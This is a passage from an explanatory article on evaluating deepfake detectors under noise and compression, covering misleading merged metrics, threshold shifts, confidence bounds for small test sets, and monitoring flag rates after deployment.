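No user would get the detector that the merged row seems to describe, which catches most fakes and wrongly flags about half of the real clips. Someone with clean recordings would get a much better one, and someone with noisy recordings would get one that is almost useless.

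The merged figures also depend on how many noisy clips the developers included. If noisy clips made up only 10% of the test, the merged TNR would be 81.8% and accuracy would be 86.3%. The detector would seem slightly worse than on clean audio, although it still misclassifies almost every noisy real clip.

Merging results can also make opposite failures cancel out. Combining DFFreq's results on compressed and speckled text-heavy images in equal parts gives a TPR of 49.8% and a TNR of 50.6%, which look like random guessing.

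A score that doesn't depend on a threshold can hide differences in the same way. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a method that adds slight noise to an image and measures how much a neural network's description of it changes. Its AUC was 0.69 across seven image generators combined, but 0.93 for BigGAN and 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it ranked the classes the wrong way round more often than not.

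*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) reports a confusion matrix for each kind of damage. Under one manipulation, "regrain", the detector caught all 122 fakes and wrongly flagged two of the 118 real images. Under JPEG compression, its errors were two missed fakes. These numbers are tiny, but the errors changed from false alarms to missed fakes, which accuracy would not show.

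### Degrading only the fakes

If the speech detector's developers add noise only to the fakes, its tendency to label noisy clips as fake improves its results. It then catches 490 of the 500 fakes and clears 450 of the 500 real clips, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If its scores for the two classes form equally wide bell curves, its AUC rises from 0.965 to 0.99. Under the same assumption, its AUC is 0.68 when both classes are noisy.

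Something similar probably happened when Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six face-swap detectors in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They took real photographs from three face collections and made fakes with the programs SimSwap and Inswapper. To test JPEG compression, they compressed the fakes at several quality levels, but they don't mention compressing the real photographs. The AUC of two detectors, MAT and FF, rose with heavier compression. The table gives some results over the three collections at JPEG quality 75.

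| Detector | Source of fakes | AUC, original fakes | AUC, compressed fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | SimSwap | 0.797 | 0.881 |
| MAT | Inswapper | 0.803 | 0.902 |
| FF | SimSwap | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| CADDM | SimSwap | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| SBI | SimSwap | 0.955 | 0.855 |

On the CelebA-HQ collection, MAT had an AUC of 0.49 on SimSwap's fakes before compression, with an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 0.666. A detector that always answered "fake" would get almost exactly the same accuracy and F1 on a balanced test. Compressing the fakes raised MAT's AUC to 0.72. MAT had been unable to separate real faces from swapped ones, but it could partly separate uncompressed files from compressed ones.

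Pirogov and Artemev recognise that compression gives MAT and FF a signal for scoring the images as fake. That signal would be useless, or harmful, if genuine users also sent compressed photographs. Compressing only the fakes may also exaggerate how much performance SBI and CADDM lose. If compression makes any image look more real to them, compressing the real photographs too would restore some of the gap between real and fake scores.

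One could defend the design as a simulation of fraud, since a fraudster can choose to compress a fake. It does show whether compression helps fakes escape detection, if the researchers report the TPR at the shipped threshold. But a higher AUC in this test doesn't show that the detector has become better at finding fakes.

A rise in AUC isn't always an artefact. Zhou and Wang tested a method that scores an image by how accurately another program can reconstruct it, and heavy compression raised its AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. They compressed both classes, but the real images had started as JPEG files and the fakes as PNG files, which lose no detail. When they first saved every image as a high-quality JPEG, the AUC still rose, but only from 0.749 to 0.760.

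Almost all the remaining rise came from BigGAN's images, for which the AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979. Compression may really make those fakes easier to recognise with this method. The experiment also shows that applying the same damage to both classes may not be enough if their files have different histories.

Testing each class separately can show what a detector has learned. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on compressed real photographs and uncompressed generated images. The detectors missed many more generated images when these were compressed, but compression may have erased traces of the generator. The researchers therefore also compressed real photographs, which contain no such traces. One detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It labelled 80% of the uncompressed photographs correctly, 95% after light compression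 and 100% after heavy compression.

### Why the threshold should stay fixed

Noise can change a detector's labels without changing how well it ranks the inputs. *DFD-Lab* (Rybarczyk, Roszkowski and Komorowski, 2026) tested three detectors of fake video. Under JPEG compression, one detector's AUC barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.968, but its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.4%. A misplaced threshold could explain the drop in accuracy, which AUC alone would not have shown.

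Another of their results shows why readers need the baselines. On videos from a different collection, one detector had an AUC of 0.504, close to random ranking, but an accuracy of 65.5%. The detector may have favoured the more common class. The results table doesn't give the class mix, so readers can't compare 65.5% with the accuracy of giving the same answer every time.

In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) tested ten speech deepfake detectors against 18 kinds of corruption, including background noise, echo, pitch changes and compression. They report AUC, equal error rate (EER), and accuracy at the EER threshold. Accuracy at that threshold is 1 − EER whatever the mix of classes, so it adds no information to the EER. The clean-audio figures match this formula for nine of the ten detectors. The tenth has an accuracy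 of 99.24% and an EER of 0.076%, which may be a misplaced decimal point for 0.76%.

At this threshold, a detector can't favour either class. If noise raised all the hypothetical detector's scores by two standard deviations, its benchmark accuracy would still be 90%, but at the shipped threshold it would flag 76% of the real clips.

The paper doesn't state whether the researchers set a new EER threshold for each corruption. If they kept the clean one, a shift in the scores would affect accuracy, but readers couldn't tell which class had more errors. For example, an echo with a 0.1-second delay reduced the Wave2Vec2 detector's accuracy to 55.8%. At a new EER threshold, it would have got about 44% of each class wrong. At the clean threshold, it might have labelled nearly everything fake, nearly everything real, or a mixture. The published figures don't show the TPR, the TNR or the share of clips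 flagged at the threshold a user would have.

In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) built separate test sets, each with a single level of background noise, ranging from barely noticeable to stronger than the speech. Their confusion matrices showed that detectors often mistook noisy real speech for fake speech, especially when the researchers had trained only the final layer. But they published accuracy, AUC and EER instead of the matrices, so readers can't tell how many real clips the detectors flagged as fake at each noise level.

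### How many real clips are enough

A small test can reveal a collapse without measuring it precisely. In *VendorBench-100*, GLM-5.2 labelled none of the 21 real images correctly. If its true TNR were t, the chance of this result would be (1 − t)²¹, which is 5% when t is about 13%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the TNR is therefore about 13%, so the detector might still label one real image in eight correctly.

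Drug-safety researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. They often use the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at 3/n for n patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 21 images it gives 14%, slightly above the exact figure. The next table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), to show how many real clips are needed for a tighter bound if the detector gets all of them wrong.

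| Upper bound on TNR | Real clips needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the detector correctly labeled one of 59 real clips rather than none, the upper bound on its rate of correct answers for real clips would be about 8% instead of 5%.

The same calculation shows why a perfect score on real images is limited evidence. TruthScan classified all 21 real images correctly, but its FPR could still be as high as 13%. At that rate, if 1% of the images in use were fake and TruthScan caught 35% of them, as it did in the test, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

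Each noise level needs its own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule of three separately to subgroups of patients in the same way. Dividing 300 real clips among ten noise levels leaves 30 at each, so even if the detector gets all 30 wrong, the upper bound on its accuracy for real clips at that level is about 10%. Using all 300 at every level lowers each bound to 1%. But ten noisy copies of the same clip don't count as ten independent clips when estimating a single rate.

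These bounds cover only sampling error. They assume that the test clips are a random sample of those the detector will process, whereas VendorBench used hand-picked images.

### Monitoring a detector without labels

After release, developers usually don't know which clips are fake, but they can count how many the detector flags. The share it flags, called the predicted-positive rate, follows the same formula as a judge's pass rate. In the balanced speech example, noise raises this rate from 50% to 95%. If only 5% of clips were fake, noise would raise it from 14% to 92%. On clean audio, the rate in batches of 500 clips would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points around 14%, so a batch above 19% would be worth investigating.

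A jump in the share of clips flagged is a warning that noise may be affecting the detector, but an increase in fakes can also cause one. If the speech detector flagged 80% of a batch, its clean-audio rates (90% TPR and 10% FPR) would imply that 87.5% of the clips were fake. But a batch with 50% fakes could produce the same flagged share if noise had raised the FPR to 70% and left the TPR unchanged.

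Counting flags separately for each phone line, file format or recording device can help locate the problem. If noise affected only a tenth of the clips, the overall rate in use would rise from 14% to about 22%, while the rate for the affected clips would be 92%. A steady rate doesn't prove that the detector works. On a balanced stream, flagging clips by coin toss would give a rate of 50%, the same as the detector's rate on clean audio.

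With more than two classes, developers can compare the whole set of predicted shares with the true ones. Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Panda*, did this for CLIP, a general-purpose image model, on photographs from ten equally common classes. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave each class over all the images, then added up the absolute differences between these averages and the true shares:

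distance = Σ |predicted share − true share|.

The distance is zero when the shares match. With ten equal classes, a model that always gives the same class a probability of 100% has a distance of 1.8. All 15 kinds of image corruption increased CLIP's distance.

The distance can also reveal a failure as it develops. Deng and colleagues split 10,000 noisy photographs into ten consecutive groups and measured the distance in each while a method called Tent adjusted the model to the incoming images. The distance grew from group to group, and accuracy soon fell.

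A lower distance doesn't guarantee accurate labels. The paper's method, also called Panda, estimates the effect of the corruption from shuffled pieces of the images and subtracts it. This reduced the distance for all 15 corruptions but raised CLIP's average accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.6%.

Averaging probabilities can hide a one-class predictor. If half the clips are fake and a detector gives every clip a 51% probability of being fake, the distance based on probabilities is only 0.02. But with a threshold of 50%, the detector labels every clip fake, and the same distance calculated from the labels is 1. Developers looking for this failure should also compare the share of clips given each label.

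Both versions also require the true shares, which are rarely known once a detector is in use. Developers could instead use the predicted shares from an earlier period when the detector worked well, but the distance would then rise whenever the real mix of classes changed.

A small sample of known negatives can show whether a jump in flags came from more fakes or from noise. The developers could make 20 new recordings of real people over the affected phone line and run the detector on them. The detector should flag about two of the 20 if the jump came from more fakes, and about 18 if it came from the noise in the example. Known fakes would be much less useful, because the detector would flag about 18 of 20 on clean audio and 19 or 20 under noise.

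Detecting milder failures takes more recordings. If noise had raised the FPR from 10% to 25%, the developers could test 40 real clips and treat eight or more flags as a sign of the increase. This rule would detect the change about 82% of the time and give a false alarm about 4% of the time.

The recordings must pass through the same equipment as the suspect clips, because the detector would probably label old studio recordings correctly, which would hide the fault. The developers also need to know that the speech is real without relying on the detector. If they chose only clips that the detector had already labelled "real", they would find no false positives however badly it was failing.
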